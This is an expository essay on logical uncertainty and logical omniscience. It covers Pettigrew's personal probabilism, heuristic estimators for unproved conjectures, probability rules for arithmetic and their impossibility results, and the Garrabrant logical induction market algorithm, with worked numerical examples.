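A bookmaker who has not seen the proof is in the same position as she is. He can offer her the two bets, but for all he knows he might lose $9.20. He can be sure of making money only if he knows that A entails C. A bookmaker who knows this can take her money, but so can one who has looked inside the envelope. We would not call her irrational for losing to someone who had seen the number, and it is not clear why we should call her irrational for losing to someone who had only seen the proof.

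De Finetti's theorem can be adapted to show when she is safe. Suppose we can divide a total weight of 1 among her personally possible worlds so that her credence in each sentence is the weight of the worlds where it is true. Then any bet that she buys for less than its value by her credences, or sells for more, has a positive average result. So does any combination of these bets, and a combination with a positive average can't lose in every world. The envelope credences pass this test with the following weights:

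| World | Weight | Result of both bets |
|---|---|---|
| A and C are true | 0.3 | −$0.80 |
| only A is true | 0.3 | +$9.20 |
| only C is true | 0.2 | −$10.80 |
| neither is true | 0.2 | −$0.80 |

The average result is a gain of 20 cents, even though the only world in which she gains is impossible.

Pettigrew uses the name "Personal Probabilism" for the requirement that such weights exist. This requirement becomes stricter as a person rules out more worlds. Take three sentences, X, Y and Z, where Z is "X or Y" but the person hasn't noticed.

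| What she has learned | Worlds left | Credences she may have |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 8 | any |
| Z is "X or Y" | 4 | Z at least as high as X and as Y, and no higher than their sum |
| also that X and Y can't both be true | 3 | Z equal to the sum of X and Y |

If she did all the logical reasoning there is to do, she would end up with the usual axioms.

### Filling in a truth table

Pettigrew's main example is a first-year student who has just learned to use truth tables and has to find out whether this formula is a tautology:

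((p → q) → p) → p.

Logicians call it Peirce's law because it appears in Peirce's 1885 paper. The student understands every symbol, but Pettigrew thinks it is obviously not irrational for her to be unsure at first and to become more confident with each row she completes.

Suppose she begins with a credence of 0.6 that the formula is true in all four rows and, for each row, a credence of 0.1 that it is false only there. She fills in the table from the top, and each time she finds the formula true in a row, she rules out the possibility that it is false there.

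| p | q | p → q | (p → q) → p | Peirce's law | Her credence that it is a tautology |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | true | true | true | 0.6/0.9 = 0.67 |
| true | false | false | true | true | 0.6/0.8 = 0.75 |
| false | true | true | false | true | 0.6/0.7 = 0.86 |
| false | false | true | false | true | 0.6/0.6 = 1 |

The usual probability axioms require her credence to start at 1 and stay there. On Pettigrew's account, she learns from each row much as she would from drawing balls from an urn, by ruling out possibilities and adjusting her credences to fit.

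In this example she has a credence in every possibility she rules out, so she can use the ordinary updating rule. People also learn things they had no sentence for. When the person in the earlier example realises that Z is "X or Y", she rules out four worlds, but none of her three sentences expresses what she has learned. Pettigrew argues that a theory of logical learning must cover both kinds of case. Garber's model covers the first kind, but his reasoner also has to understand what "T entails E" means, and someone who has credences only in T, E and "T entails E" has no sentence that expresses this meaning.

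For the second kind of case, Pettigrew recommends a rule called superconditioning. The reasoner's credences must match some way of dividing weight among her personally possible worlds. She then removes the worlds she has ruled out and scales up the remaining weights so that they add up to 1. Pettigrew proves that if the reasoner plans to update in any other way, a bookmaker can offer her one set of bets before she learns and another afterwards, which together lose in every world she regards as possible.

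### Can people rule out worlds without noticing?

A critic may object that Personal Probabilism still faces a version of the original problem. It requires people to be certain of whatever is true in all their personally possible worlds, and they may not have noticed that a particular sentence is true in all of them. Pettigrew replies that this can't happen. A sentence is true in all these worlds only if the person's own thinking has ruled out the worlds where it is false, and he says she can't have done that without realising it.

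This seems right for Peirce's law, but much less so when a person rules out worlds a few at a time. Suppose she learns "p or q" on Monday, which rules out the world where both are false. On Tuesday she learns "p or not q", which rules out the world where p is false and q is true. Now p is true in every remaining world. She will probably notice, because there are only two letters. In the chessboard puzzle, each of the 62 premises rules out some ways of placing the dominoes, and together they rule out every one. Someone can understand and accept all the premises without realising that no possibilities are left.

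Pettigrew could answer that the reasoner rules out a world only when she has worked out that it conflicts with her premises. Her list of personally possible worlds would then record the deductions she has already made, and we would still need an account of how she makes them. Pettigrew openly leaves that account to others. Bjerring and Skipper had complained that Hacking's theory does not capture what ordinary people can and can't infer. Pettigrew suggests combining their theory with his, so that theirs describes how a person reaches a logical truth and his describes how she should then change her credences.

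### How much doubt is reasonable

Sinan Dogramaci worries instead that a rule this tolerant requires nothing of anyone, since for any claim, someone might not know enough to rule out its being false. Pettigrew answers that the rule still constrains particular people, and uses himself as an example. He has proved many times that "if p then q" entails "if not q then not p", so he has ruled out every world where this fails, and the rule requires him to be certain of it. If his credence dropped to 0.5 through some lapse, he would be breaking the rule.

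He also thinks that people can be at fault for not reasoning enough. They should work out a consequence if they can expect it to improve their later decisions, or the accuracy of their credences, enough to justify the effort. A beginner may have an excuse for doubting De Morgan's laws, but a lecturer who has derived them a hundred times does not. This standard concerns when to reason further, and it does not determine how confident the beginner should be in the meantime.

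Superconditioning also leaves a great deal open, because different weights can produce the same credences. Suppose the person with the envelope now learns that A entails C, and so rules out the world where A is true and C is false. Each column below shows weights that match her original credences of 0.6 in A and 0.5 in C.

| | First weights | Second weights | Third weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and C are true | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
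| only A is true (now ruled out) | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| only C is true | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0 |
| neither is true | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| New credence in A | 0.20 | 0.43 | 0.56 |
| New credence in C | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.56 |

All three results satisfy the rule. After reading a short proof about prime numbers, she may become certain of C or only slightly more confident of it, and her credence in A may fall a little or by two thirds.

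The student is also free to choose her starting credences. We gave her a credence of 0.6 that Peirce's law is a tautology, but she could have started at 0.01 and divided the other 0.99 equally among the four possibilities in which the law fails in exactly one row. After three rows without a failure, she would still be about 96% confident that the law fails in the fourth. She would then fill in that row and become certain that the law is a tautology, without having broken any of Pettigrew's rules.

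## Probabilities for statements not yet proved

Pettigrew's rules let the student start with almost any credence that Peirce's law is a tautology. For some mathematical questions, there is more reason to choose a particular credence. One example, from the forum LessWrong, is the googolth digit of pi (a googol is 10¹⁰⁰). Nobody knows whether this digit is odd, and 0.5 seems the right credence that it is. This is logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about what follows from what one already knows, or about the result of a computation not yet carried out.

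### Is 10¹² + 39 prime?

Suppose someone wonders whether 1,000,000,000,039 is prime. According to the prime number theorem, about one in ln n whole numbers near n is prime, where ln is the natural logarithm. Since ln(10¹²) is about 27.6, she can start with a credence of 1/27.6, or about 3.6%, before she starts testing the number.

| What she has worked out | Share of numbers that pass this test | Her credence that it is prime |
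|---|---|---|
| nothing yet | – | 3.6% |
| it is odd | 1/2 | 7.2% |
| 3 does not divide it | 2/3 | 10.9% |
| 5 does not divide it | 4/5 | 13.6% |
| no prime up to a million divides it | – | 100% |

Large primes pass all these tests, so by the ordinary updating rule she divides her credence by the share of numbers that pass. The early tests are easy. The last digit is 9, which rules out 2 and 5 as factors, and the digits add up to 13, which rules out 3. A number that isn't prime has a prime factor no greater than its square root, so she can settle the question by trying all 78,498 primes below a million. None divides the number, so it is prime.

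She observed nothing new, so only computation changed her credence. The digits and the definition of "prime" had settled the answer before she began, and the probability axioms would therefore have required a credence of 1 throughout. Still, her credences were not arbitrary. Before she looked at the last digit, she could expect her credence to move to 7.2% or 0 with equal probability, which averages to 3.6%.

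She can't always treat the tests as independent of one another. If she did so for every prime up to a million, her credence that the number is prime would rise only to about 89%, even though by then it must be prime. The results of tests for large primes depend on each other. For example, this number can't have three prime factors above 10,000, because their product would be larger than the number itself.

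LessWrong also describes an objection to giving any credence to a mathematical falsehood. The googolth digit of pi is either odd or even. Let Q be whichever of those two claims is false. Q entails everything, including that I will win a billion dollars, so if my credence in Q is 0.5, it seems I should pay a fortune for a bet on the digit. But I don't know which claim is Q. To derive the billion dollars from "the digit is odd", I would need a proof that it is even, and with that proof my credence that it is odd would drop to 0. Until then, Pettigrew's personally possible worlds include one where the digit is odd and I don't win a billion dollars.

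Credences like these could have practical uses. The mathematician Doron Zeilberger imagined future papers reporting that Goldbach's conjecture is true with probability above 0.99999, and that proving it with certainty would cost $10 billion. MacFie (2017), in *Plausibility and probability in deductive reasoning*, models fair bets on unproved statements and comments that such "semi-rigorous" proofs would be inherently subjective.

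### Heuristic arguments

George Pólya studied how mathematicians judge unproved statements in *Mathematics and Plausible Reasoning* (1954). One pattern of reasoning he described is that if A entails B and we find B is true, A becomes more credible, especially if B had seemed unlikely. This agrees with the updating rule, which gives c(A | B) = c(A)/c(B) when A entails B. Pólya thought we can use such patterns to judge whether our confidence should rise or fall, but not by how much.

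His first example was Goldbach's conjecture about sums of two primes, which computers have confirmed up to 4 × 10¹⁸. There is also an argument for expecting it to be true. An even number N can be split into two whole numbers in about N/2 ways. Each part is prime with a chance of roughly 1/ln N, so if the two parts are unrelated, we should expect about

N / (2 (ln N)²)

ways of writing N as the sum of two primes. For N = 100 this gives 2.4, while the true number is 6. For N = 10¹² it gives about 655 million, and above 4 × 10¹⁸ it gives more than 10¹⁵. A larger exception to the conjecture would require all of those pairs to fail. If they were independent, the odds against even one exception would be a number with hundreds of trillions of digits.

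Arguments like this fall short of proof because of a step that Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) identify in *Formalizing the presumption of independence* and call by that name. When we have estimates for the probabilities of A and B but know of no connection between them, we multiply the estimates by default to get the probability of both. The rest of such an argument can be ordinary deduction.

Their main example is the conjecture that there are infinitely many twin primes, pairs of primes such as 11 and 13 that differ by 2. If we treat "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" as independent, we expect about N/(ln N)² pairs below N. We can then correct for connections we notice. If x is an odd prime, x + 2 is also odd, which doubles its chance of being prime. But x + 2 is then a multiple of 3 half the time instead of a third, which reduces the estimate by a quarter. The corrections for 5 and 7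 reduce it by another 1/16 and 1/36. Together, all the known corrections raise the original estimate by about 32%. Adding up the corrected chances for every x below a billion gives an estimate of 3,425,308 pairs, and the true number is 3,424,506.

The same method gives a false answer about primes that differ by 1. It assigns probability 1 to there being infinitely many such pairs, until we take into account that either x or x + 1 must be even, which makes 2 and 3 the only pair. Christiano and colleagues conclude that these probabilities measure only how far the numbers might depart from the estimate by chance, and leave out the risk that somebody will notice a connection that overturns the estimate. Our credence in Goldbach's conjecture should allow for such a connection, so we shouldn't simply adopt the enormous odds that the method gives in its favour.

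Even so, many conjectures have support of this kind. Christiano and colleagues took a random sample of Wikipedia's 105 pages on unsolved problems in number theory and estimated that they could find a heuristic argument they considered convincing for more than three quarters of the 105. They warn against taking this figure too seriously because they judged the arguments themselves. The method also applies outside number theory. For example, SHA-256 is a standard procedure for scrambling data into a string of 256 bits. If each of the 2²⁵⁶ possible 256-bit inputs independently has a 1 in 2²⁵⁶ chance of producing 256 zeros, the probability that at least one does is 1 − 1/e, or about 63%.

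### A conjecture that held for 906 million numbers

A conjecture Pólya proposed in 1919 shows the danger of relying on checked cases. It concerns how many prime factors each number has, counting repeats, so that 12 = 2 × 2 × 3 has three. Up to 10, the numbers 2, 3, 5, 7 and 8 have an odd number of prime factors, while 1, 4, 6, 9 and 10 have an even number. Pólya conjectured that, up to any limit from 2 onwards, the numbers with an even number of prime factors never outnumber those with an odd number.

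C. B. Haselgrove proved the conjecture false in 1958, and R. Sherman Lehman found a counterexample two years later. Minoru Tanaka identified the smallest counterexample, 906,150,257, in 1980. A check of the first 900 million numbers would have found no exception.

These checks are much weaker evidence than they seem, because they are not independent. The difference between the two counts changes by only 1 at each step, so if the odd kind leads by 20,000, the conjecture is certain to pass the next 20,000 checks.

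The presumption of independence would have correctly suggested that Pólya's conjecture is false. If a coin toss decided whether each number had an odd or even number of prime factors, the lead would change hands infinitely often. But this model is wrong in detail, since it gives a chance of only about 1 in 38,000 that the even kind would take as long as it did to get ahead. There is a slight bias towards the odd kind. If the Riemann hypothesis is true, the odd kind's lead over the first n numbers averages about 0.68√n, but swings around this average are occasionally large enough to reverse it. A good credence in the conjecture had to take account of both the long run of numbers for which it held and the reason for expecting that run to end.

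### A procedure for weighing arguments

Christiano and colleagues want a general procedure for doing this, which they call a heuristic estimator. It would resemble a proof checker, except that it would accept arguments that don't settle a question and always return a best estimate. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the idea with the sum of the sixth decimal digits of the square roots √101 through √120. Before any calculation, the estimator should count each digit as 4.5, the average of the digits from 0 to 9. It then receives proofs of the individual digits.

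| Proofs received | Estimate of the sum |
|---|---|
| none | 20 × 4.5 = 90 |
| the digit for √101 is 5 | 90.5 |
| the digit for √102 is 4 | 90 |
| the digit for √103 is 1 | 86.5 |
| all twenty digits | 78 |

The first proof is correct but moves the estimate further from the truth. No estimator could avoid this in every case, so someone who chose which proofs to show an estimator could mislead it using only correct proofs.

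The 2022 paper lists six properties that a good estimator should have. For example, an estimate should respect any proven bounds on the quantity, and irrelevant or repeated arguments should not change it. Christiano and colleagues knew of no estimator with all six. One simple method treats every part of a logical formula as independent, but it gives "p and not p" a probability of 1/4. For a three-letter formula in the paper, this method gives 30/64, although the formula is true in only 2 of the 8 rows of its truth table. The method does not account for a connection between two parts of the formula that share a letter.

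The later paper adds that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. Let G(Y | Π) be its estimate of Y after it has received the arguments Π, and let Π′ be some of those arguments. Then

G(G(Y | Π) | Π′) = G(Y | Π′).

The estimator's best guess about its later estimate should be its current estimate, as with the 3.6% for our prime. But this test is easy to cheat, because an estimator could treat questions about its own output as a special case. Christiano and colleagues therefore also consider a stricter test, in which errors must average out over a known collection of problems and be unrelated to certain simple predictors. For one kind of problem, they prove that computing a linear estimator that passes is at least as hard as counting the rows of a truth table in which a formula is true, so meeting the stricter test can take too much computation.

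### One rule for every sentence

Logicians have taken a more general approach, which is to look for a single rule that assigns a probability to every sentence of a language. In 1964 Haim Gaifman studied such rules for first-order logic. He proposed a condition that links a claim about "some" number to its individual cases:

P(some number is F) = the limit, as n grows, of P(0 is F, or 1 is F, …, or n is F).

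Hutter, Ng and colleagues (2012), in *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic*, wanted a rule that also learns from cases, and they show how easily a rule can fail to. Suppose we number the ravens and give each one an independent probability of 1/2 of being black. However many black ravens we see, the probability that the next one is black stays at 1/2, and we remain certain that some raven is not black. Independence is a sensible default for two events with no known connection, but assuming it for every case at once prevents us from learning that the cases are connected.

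Hutter and colleagues solve this by giving general claims some probability from the start. They list all the sentences that are true in at least one suitable world, roughly a world where any difference shows up in something that has a name. For each sentence, they choose a suitable world where it is true. The ith world gets probability 1/(i(i + 1)), so the probabilities are 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on, which add up to 1. The probability of a sentence is the total for the chosen worlds where it is true. This rule satisfies Gaifman's condition, and as more black ravens appear, the probability that all ravens are black approaches 1. But no program can always tell which sentences belong on the list. Hutter and colleagues call a reasoner that uses their method "fictitious, since many operations are incomputable".

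In *Logical Prior Probability*, Demski (2012) defines a sentence's probability as the chance that it ends up in a theory built at random. A process draws sentences one after another, with short sentences more likely than long ones, and discards any that contradict those already accepted. (In a version that Hahn describes, the chance of drawing a sentence is proportional to 2 to the power of minus its length.) For every sentence, the process eventually accepts either it or its negation. Demski proves that these probabilities are coherent.

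Nobody can run this process exactly, because no general method can establish that a set of sentences is free of contradictions. Demski's approximation repeatedly builds a random theory, searching for contradictions for a limited time and raising the limit with each new theory. As the number of theories grows, the share that contain a given sentence approaches that sentence's probability.

The probabilities in these proposals do not describe the uncertainty of a person testing whether 10¹² + 39 is prime. A coherent rule that gives Peano's axioms for arithmetic a probability of 1 must also give "10¹² + 39 is prime" a probability of 1, because the statement follows from the axioms. It can give intermediate probabilities only to statements that the axioms neither prove nor refute. The approximations can give them to more statements, but do not specifically yield 3.6% or 13.6%. Christiano and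 colleagues similarly object that formal rules of this kind would not recognise a good heuristic argument when first given one.

### Why no program can be coherent and certain of arithmetic

Demski could only approximate his probabilities, and a cleverer design would not have removed this limitation. Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026), in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, prove that no program can compute probabilities that meet two conditions:

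- Every theorem of Peano arithmetic has a probability of 1.
- If Peano arithmetic proves that two sentences can't both be true, the probability that one or the other is true is the sum of their probabilities.

Suppose that a program could compute such probabilities as accurately as we like. We could then use it to build a theory by going through all the sentences of arithmetic in order. For each sentence S, we compare

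P(the theory so far, and S) and P(the theory so far, and not S).

These two probabilities add up to the probability of the theory so far, which is above 0, so at least one of them must be above 0. The program calculates both more and more accurately until the results show that one is positive. We then add the corresponding statement, S or "not S", to the theory and move on to the next one.

The resulting theory is complete, because it contains either each sentence or its negation. It is consistent, because a contradiction has probability 0 and we never let the probability fall to 0. It contains every theorem of Peano arithmetic, because the negation of a theorem also has probability 0. And a program could determine whether any given sentence belongs to it.

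No such theory exists. If one did, let R be the program that accepts the sentences in the theory and rejects all others. Using Kurt Gödel's methods, we can construct a sentence G that Peano arithmetic proves equivalent to "R rejects G". R always finishes, and Peano arithmetic can prove the result of any computation that finishes. If R accepts G, then Peano arithmetic proves that R doesn't reject G, and so proves "not G". The theory would then contain both G and "not G", which is impossible. If R rejects G, then Peano arithmetic proves G, so the theory would contain a sentence that R rejected, which is also impossible.

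This proof doesn't depend on how much time the program has, so even a computer with unlimited time and memory could not be logically omniscient about arithmetic.

### What arithmetic can define

Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel start from two requirements that the philosopher Hilary Putnam set for a logic of scientific reasoning. Its language should be rich enough for science, and so must include arithmetic, and its probabilities should be accessible to reasoners. Ideally, a program could compute them. A much weaker requirement is that they be definable in arithmetic, which means that some formula about whole numbers fixes the probability of each sentence to any accuracy, even if no program can compute it. Several natural proposals do not meet even this weaker requirement.

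| What we require, besides additivity | Can arithmetic define the probabilities? | Can a program compute them? |
|---|---|---|
| probability 1 for every truth about the ordinary whole numbers | no | no |
| probability 1 for every theorem of Peano arithmetic, and Gaifman's condition | no | no |
| probability 1 for every theorem of Peano arithmetic | yes, for some choices | no |

The first result follows from Alfred Tarski's theorem that no formula of arithmetic picks out exactly the true sentences of arithmetic. If arithmetic could define the probabilities, "has probability 1" would be such a formula.

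The second result is more surprising because it requires certainty only about theorems. Take Goldbach's conjecture again. Peano arithmetic can settle whether any particular even number is an exception. If the conjecture is true, the probability of an exception among the first n numbers is therefore 0 for every n. By Gaifman's condition, the probability of any exception is then also 0, so the conjecture has probability 1. If the conjecture is false, Peano arithmetic proves that there is an exception, so the conjecture has probability 0. Mercier and colleagues extend this reasoning step by step to every sentence of arithmetic. Gaifman's condition, which helped Hutter's reasoner learn about ravens, therefore rules out uncertainty about arithmetic once theorems are certain. The probabilities coincide with truth, and Tarski's theorem applies again.

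They also claim that Gaifman's condition follows automatically if we consider only worlds where everything has a name. This seems to need a further assumption about adding infinitely many probabilities. Suppose we are certain that exactly one of infinitely many ravens is white, but give each particular raven probability 0 of being white. The probability that some raven is white is then 1, while the probability that one of the first n is white is 0 for every n. This violates Gaifman's condition without violating any rule about finite sums. It doesn't affect the table, because the first result doesn't use the condition.

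Dropping Gaifman's condition gives the third result. We can start with the theorems of Peano arithmetic and go through all other sentences, adding each one unless what we already have refutes it. This produces a complete theory that is definable in arithmetic, and we can give its sentences a probability of 1 and all others a probability of 0. Averaging several such theories gives probabilities in between. A program can produce a series of guesses that approaches each of these probabilities, but we can never learn from it how close the guesses are. Mercier and colleagues consider this useless to finite reasoners, for whom they think a near miss is no better than a large error.

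They suggest, as one direction for further research, no longer requiring certainty about all theorems. A reasoner might have to be certain of B only once she has learned both A and "if A then B", and some of the worlds she considers could be impossible, as in Hacking's and Pettigrew's theories. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) instead lets a program's credences become coherent only in the limit.

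Gaifman had suggested a different restriction in 2004, in a paper on reasoning with limited resources. He required coherence only over a limited set of sentences, and counted only proofs that stay within that set. If the set covers division by 2, 3 and 5 but not by the remaining 78,495 primes, a reasoner can have a credence of either 13.6% or 50% that 10¹² + 39 is prime without breaking any rule. To choose between them, the reasoner needs to know how common primes are.

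## Logical induction

No program can compute coherent credences that give every theorem of Peano arithmetic a probability of 1. In 2016, Garrabrant and colleagues proposed a weaker requirement that a program can meet. They kept the idea behind the Dutch book argument but put a limit on the bookmaker, who could otherwise use any logical fact, however hard it is to discover. Their bookmakers are programs that must decide on their bets in polynomial time, and the reasoner has to make sure that none of them can go on winning from her for ever. (Hacking's bookmaker, who knows no more logic than his customer, was an earlier step in this direction.)

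### A market in sentences

In this theory, the reasoner learns theorems from a deductive process, a program that adds sentences to a list each day and never removes any. In the standard example, the list on day n contains every theorem of Peano arithmetic with a proof of at most n characters.

Each day, the reasoner also sets a price between 0 and 1 for every sentence. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 0.75 expresses a credence of 75%. She must buy and sell shares at her own prices. She must set the prices explicitly, because the theory separates what she already believes from what she could work out. Most people know at a glance that 1 + 1 is even, but they have to count the ones to tell whether a long sum of ones is even.

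The traders are programs. On day n, a trader places orders that depend on the prices so far. It must compute its strategy in time polynomial in n, so it can run for longer each day. Its orders must also vary continuously with the prices, so a tiny change in price can't switch it from buying a whole share to selling one.

This second condition prevents a paradox. We can use Gödel's methods to write a sentence that is true exactly when its own price today is below 0.5. If the price is below 0.5, the sentence is true and its shares are underpriced. Otherwise, it is false and its shares are worthless. A trader that bought a share below 0.5 and sold one otherwise would profit at any price. But if a continuous trader buys at some prices and sells at others, there is a price in between at which it does neither.

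### What counts as beating the market

Suppose the reasoner prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 0.5 every day, a trader buys one share a day, and the sentence appears on the list on day 10. Until then, the list doesn't rule out that the shares are worthless, so on day 9 the trader could be down $4.50. From day 10 onwards, every share is worth $1, a gain of 50 cents each. The trader's total gain is $5 on day 10 and $50 on day 100, and it keeps growing.

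To generalize this, Garrabrant and colleagues value a trader's holdings in every world that the list has not yet ruled out. A world here is any way of making each sentence true or false that respects "and", "or" and "not" and makes everything on the list true. Many of these worlds are impossible and remain only because the list does not yet include the sentences that would rule them out, so they resemble Pettigrew's personally possible worlds. A trader exploits the market if the value of its holdings, taken over all days and all the worlds remaining on each day, has a lower limit but no upper limit.

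A trader can exploit the market even if none of the sentences it holds shares in is ever proved. Suppose the list eventually includes "p or q" but never includes either p or q on its own. A trader that buys ten shares in p at 20 cents and ten in q at 30 cents spends $5. Once "p or q" is on the list, at least one of the two is true in every remaining world, so the shares are worth at least $10. If the prices stay the same, the trader can repeat this without limit.

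A market meets the logical induction criterion, and is called a logical inductor, if no polynomial-time trader exploits it. The exact time limit isn't essential. If traders had to finish within about n² steps, for example, the criterion would be easier to meet, but the reasoner could miss more patterns.

### How to find the prices

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a program can find suitable prices for any deductive process. Their algorithm begins by combining all the traders into one. No general method can tell which programs run in polynomial time, so the algorithm pairs every program with every polynomial and stops the program when it reaches the polynomial's time limit. The list of pairs includes every polynomial-time trader, and on day n the algorithm uses the first n traders on it.

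One trader with unlimited losses could ruin the combination, so the algorithm gives each trader a budget. For every whole number b, it copies the trader and scales down the copy's orders so that the copy can't lose more than $b in any remaining world. The copy of the kth trader with budget b gets a weight of 1/2ᵏ⁺ᵇ, so all the copies together can't lose more than $2. If some trader could exploit the market, one of its copies could too. The combined trader would then get a fixed fraction of that copy's unlimited gains and lose at most $2 on the other copies, so it would also exploit the market.

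The algorithm therefore only has to find prices that the combined trader can't exploit. Suppose there is one sentence, with price p, and two traders. The first orders 0.7 − p shares. The second has half the weight and orders 0.1 − p, where a negative order is a sale. Their combined order is

(0.7 − p) + ½(0.1 − p) = 0.75 − 1.5p.

At p = 0.5 this is zero, because the first trader buys 0.2 of a share and the second, after weighting, sells 0.2. One of them gains what the other loses, whether the sentence is true or false.

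With many sentences, the order for one may depend on the prices of others, so we can't find the prices one at a time. Instead, we can use a rule that raises the price of whatever the combined trader would buy and lowers the price of whatever it would sell, keeping every price between $0 and $1. If the rule is continuous, Brouwer's fixed point theorem implies that it leaves at least one set of prices unchanged. For each sentence, the combined trader then either doesn't trade, buys at $1, or sells at $0, so it can't profit.

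The prices at the fixed point may not be rational numbers, so the algorithm searches for rational prices nearby. On day n, it accepts prices at which the combined trader can gain at most 1/2ⁿ dollars in any world. The trader's total gain never exceeds 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = $1. The combined trader therefore doesn't exploit the market, so no polynomial-time trader does.

### The price of a digit of pi

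Let the nth sentence say that a certain very distant digit of pi is 7. The positions of these digits increase so fast that the reasoner has to price each sentence long before anyone can compute the digit. Suppose she keeps pricing them at 0.2. If about one in ten of these digits is a 7, a trader that sells a share receives 20 cents and has to pay $1 about a tenth of the time. On average it earns

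0.2 − 0.1 × 1 = 0.1

dollars a share.

A good average isn't enough to exploit the market. If the trader sold a share every day, it would build up unsettled bets faster than anyone could compute the digits. In some remaining world all of those digits are 7s, so its possible losses would have no limit. To avoid this, it can sell shares in one sentence and wait until someone has computed that digit before it sells any more. It should also keep its sales in proportion to its money. Suppose it starts with $1 and always sells half a share for each dollar it has. Its money then grows by 10% if the digit is not a 7 and shrinks by 40% if it is. After 100 digits, ten of which are 7s, it has

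1.1⁹⁰ × 0.6¹⁰ ≈ 32

dollars. It can't lose more than its original dollar, and if the digits go on like this, its gains have no limit.

A logical inductor therefore can't keep pricing these sentences at 0.2. Similar strategies work against any price that is repeatedly above 0.1 by some fixed margin, and a trader could buy shares if the price were repeatedly too low, so the prices must approach 0.1. Once somebody has computed a digit, the price of the sentence about it moves to 0 or 1.

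This argument assumes that the digits look random to every fast trader. Garrabrant and colleagues define this to mean that the share of true sentences tends to 0.1 in every subsequence that a polynomial-time method could pick out, including methods that use the market's own prices. Prices matter because our trader sells only when the price is high. If the digits with high prices were 7s more often than the rest, the trader might not profit from selling. Nobody has proved that the digits of pi are random in this sense. But if a fast method could predict them, traders could use it, and the prices would have to reflect it.

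The case also suggests measuring what the reasoner learns from a computation by applying Carnap and Bar-Hillel's INF to her prices. If she priced the claim that a digit is 7 at 0.1, finding out that it is true gives her −log₂ 0.1 ≈ 3.3 bits, even though it is true in every possible world. If she had already priced a theorem at 0.99 because it fitted a pattern, its proof would give her only about 0.01 bits.

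### What follows from the criterion

Garrabrant and colleagues list 17 properties that people have wanted from a theory of logical uncertainty. They designed their own theory to have only two of them: a program can carry it out, and no fast trader can exploit it. They then proved that ten others follow.

One of these results is that the price of every sentence approaches a limit. Suppose instead that some price fell below 0.4 and rose above 0.6 infinitely often. A trader could buy one share when the price was below 0.4, sell it when the price was above 0.6, and repeat this for ever. It would gain at least 20 cents each time and never risk more than 40 cents, so it would exploit the market. It is important that it never holds more than one share. A trader that bought 10 shares, then 100, then 1,000 would also make a profit each time, but its possible losses would have no limit. (The full proof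 also has to make the trader's orders continuous.)

The limit prices are coherent and give every theorem a probability of 1. If the limit price of "p or q" differed from the sum of the limit prices of p and q, for some p and q that can't both be true, a trader could keep making a profit by buying whichever was cheaper, a share in "p or q" or a share in each of p and q, and selling the other. The coherence of the limits doesn't conflict with the impossibility proof, because the program computes only the daily prices, not their limits.

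If the axioms neither prove nor refute a sentence, the limit of its price is strictly between 0 and 1. Suppose the price fell towards 0. A trader could buy one share when the price was below 1/2, another below 1/4, another below 1/8, and so on. It would spend at most $1 in total, but the value of its shares would grow without bound in a world where the sentence was true.

If Peano arithmetic is consistent, one such sentence is the claim that it is consistent. For any fixed length, such as a million symbols, a logical inductor becomes almost certain that no proof up to that length leads to a contradiction. But it never becomes almost certain that no proof at all leads to one. Its limit prices therefore violate Gaifman's condition. This is unavoidable because a program can approximate the prices and they give every theorem a probability of 1.

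Other results show that prices can become accurate before proofs are found. Suppose a program always prints 0, 1 or 2 but takes longer and longer to run, and the axioms can't prove in general that it prints nothing else. For each n, "the program prints 0, 1 or 2 on input n" is still a theorem, because running the program would prove it. That proof might not appear until long after day n, but the price of the nth sentence on day n approaches 1 anyway. If it fell below 0.9 infinitely often, a trader could buy a share, wait for the proof, collect $1 and start again. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to G. H. Hardy coming to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved claims after verifying enough of them.

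The prices also come to reflect the logical connections between sentences that nobody has yet settled. On day n, the prices of "it prints 0", "it prints 1" and "it prints 2" for input n add up to almost exactly 1 once n is large enough, even if nobody can tell which sentence is true. Similarly, if each group in a long series contains seven sentences, exactly three of them true, the prices in each group eventually add up to about 3. This works for any series of sentences that a fast program can write out, however hard they are to prove. So the reasoner's credences about such a series become roughly coherent long before she knows which sentences are true.

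Her credences are also well calibrated, with one qualification. If she prices infinitely many provable or refutable sentences in a series at about 0.8, and the share of them that are true approaches a limit, that limit is about 80%. But the share may not approach any limit. Suppose a series consists of blocks of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 sentences and so on. Each block has its own distant digit of pi, and its sentences are all true if that digit is even and all false if it is odd. The right price for each sentence is about 0.5. But each block contains more than 90% of the sentences up to its end, so the share of true sentences will keep rising above 90% and falling below 10%.

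The reasoner's current price for a sentence approaches the price she expects to give it later, as with the 3.6% for 10¹² + 39. She also trusts her later judgement. Roughly, if we ask her how likely a sentence is, supposing she will later give it more than 95%, she will eventually answer at least 95%.

This still holds for the paradoxical sentences. Suppose that for each n, the nth sentence is true exactly when its own price on day n is below 0.8. As n grows, the nth sentence's price on day n approaches 0.8, getting so close that no fast trader can profit by betting on which side of 0.8 it will be.

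### How much the guarantees promise

All these results are about what happens eventually. Garrabrant and colleagues say that the reasoner learns a pattern "in a timely manner" if her price for the nth sentence on day n eventually gets and stays as close as we like to the right value. But her prices may not get that close until the millionth day, or the googolth.

The criterion doesn't restrict her prices on any particular day. If she priced every sentence at 0 on day 23, including "1 + 1 = 2", and then carried on as before, she would still meet it, because a trader can win only a limited amount in one day. Even without such a lapse, her early prices can be absurd. On day 17, she might price "p and q" at 0.12 and q at 0.01, which by the usual formula would make the probability of p given q 1,200%.

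The theory therefore doesn't determine whether her credence that 10¹² + 39 is prime should be 13.6% or 50% when she has tested only a few small factors. It does imply that if she kept pricing similar claims about larger and larger numbers, and the primes among them looked random to fast traders, her prices would have to reflect how common primes are. But many questions that interest mathematicians do not come in a series. For example, Garrabrant and colleagues begin their paper by asking how much Yitang Zhang's 2014 theorem about gaps between primes should raise our confidence in the twin prime conjecture, and their criterion gives no figure.

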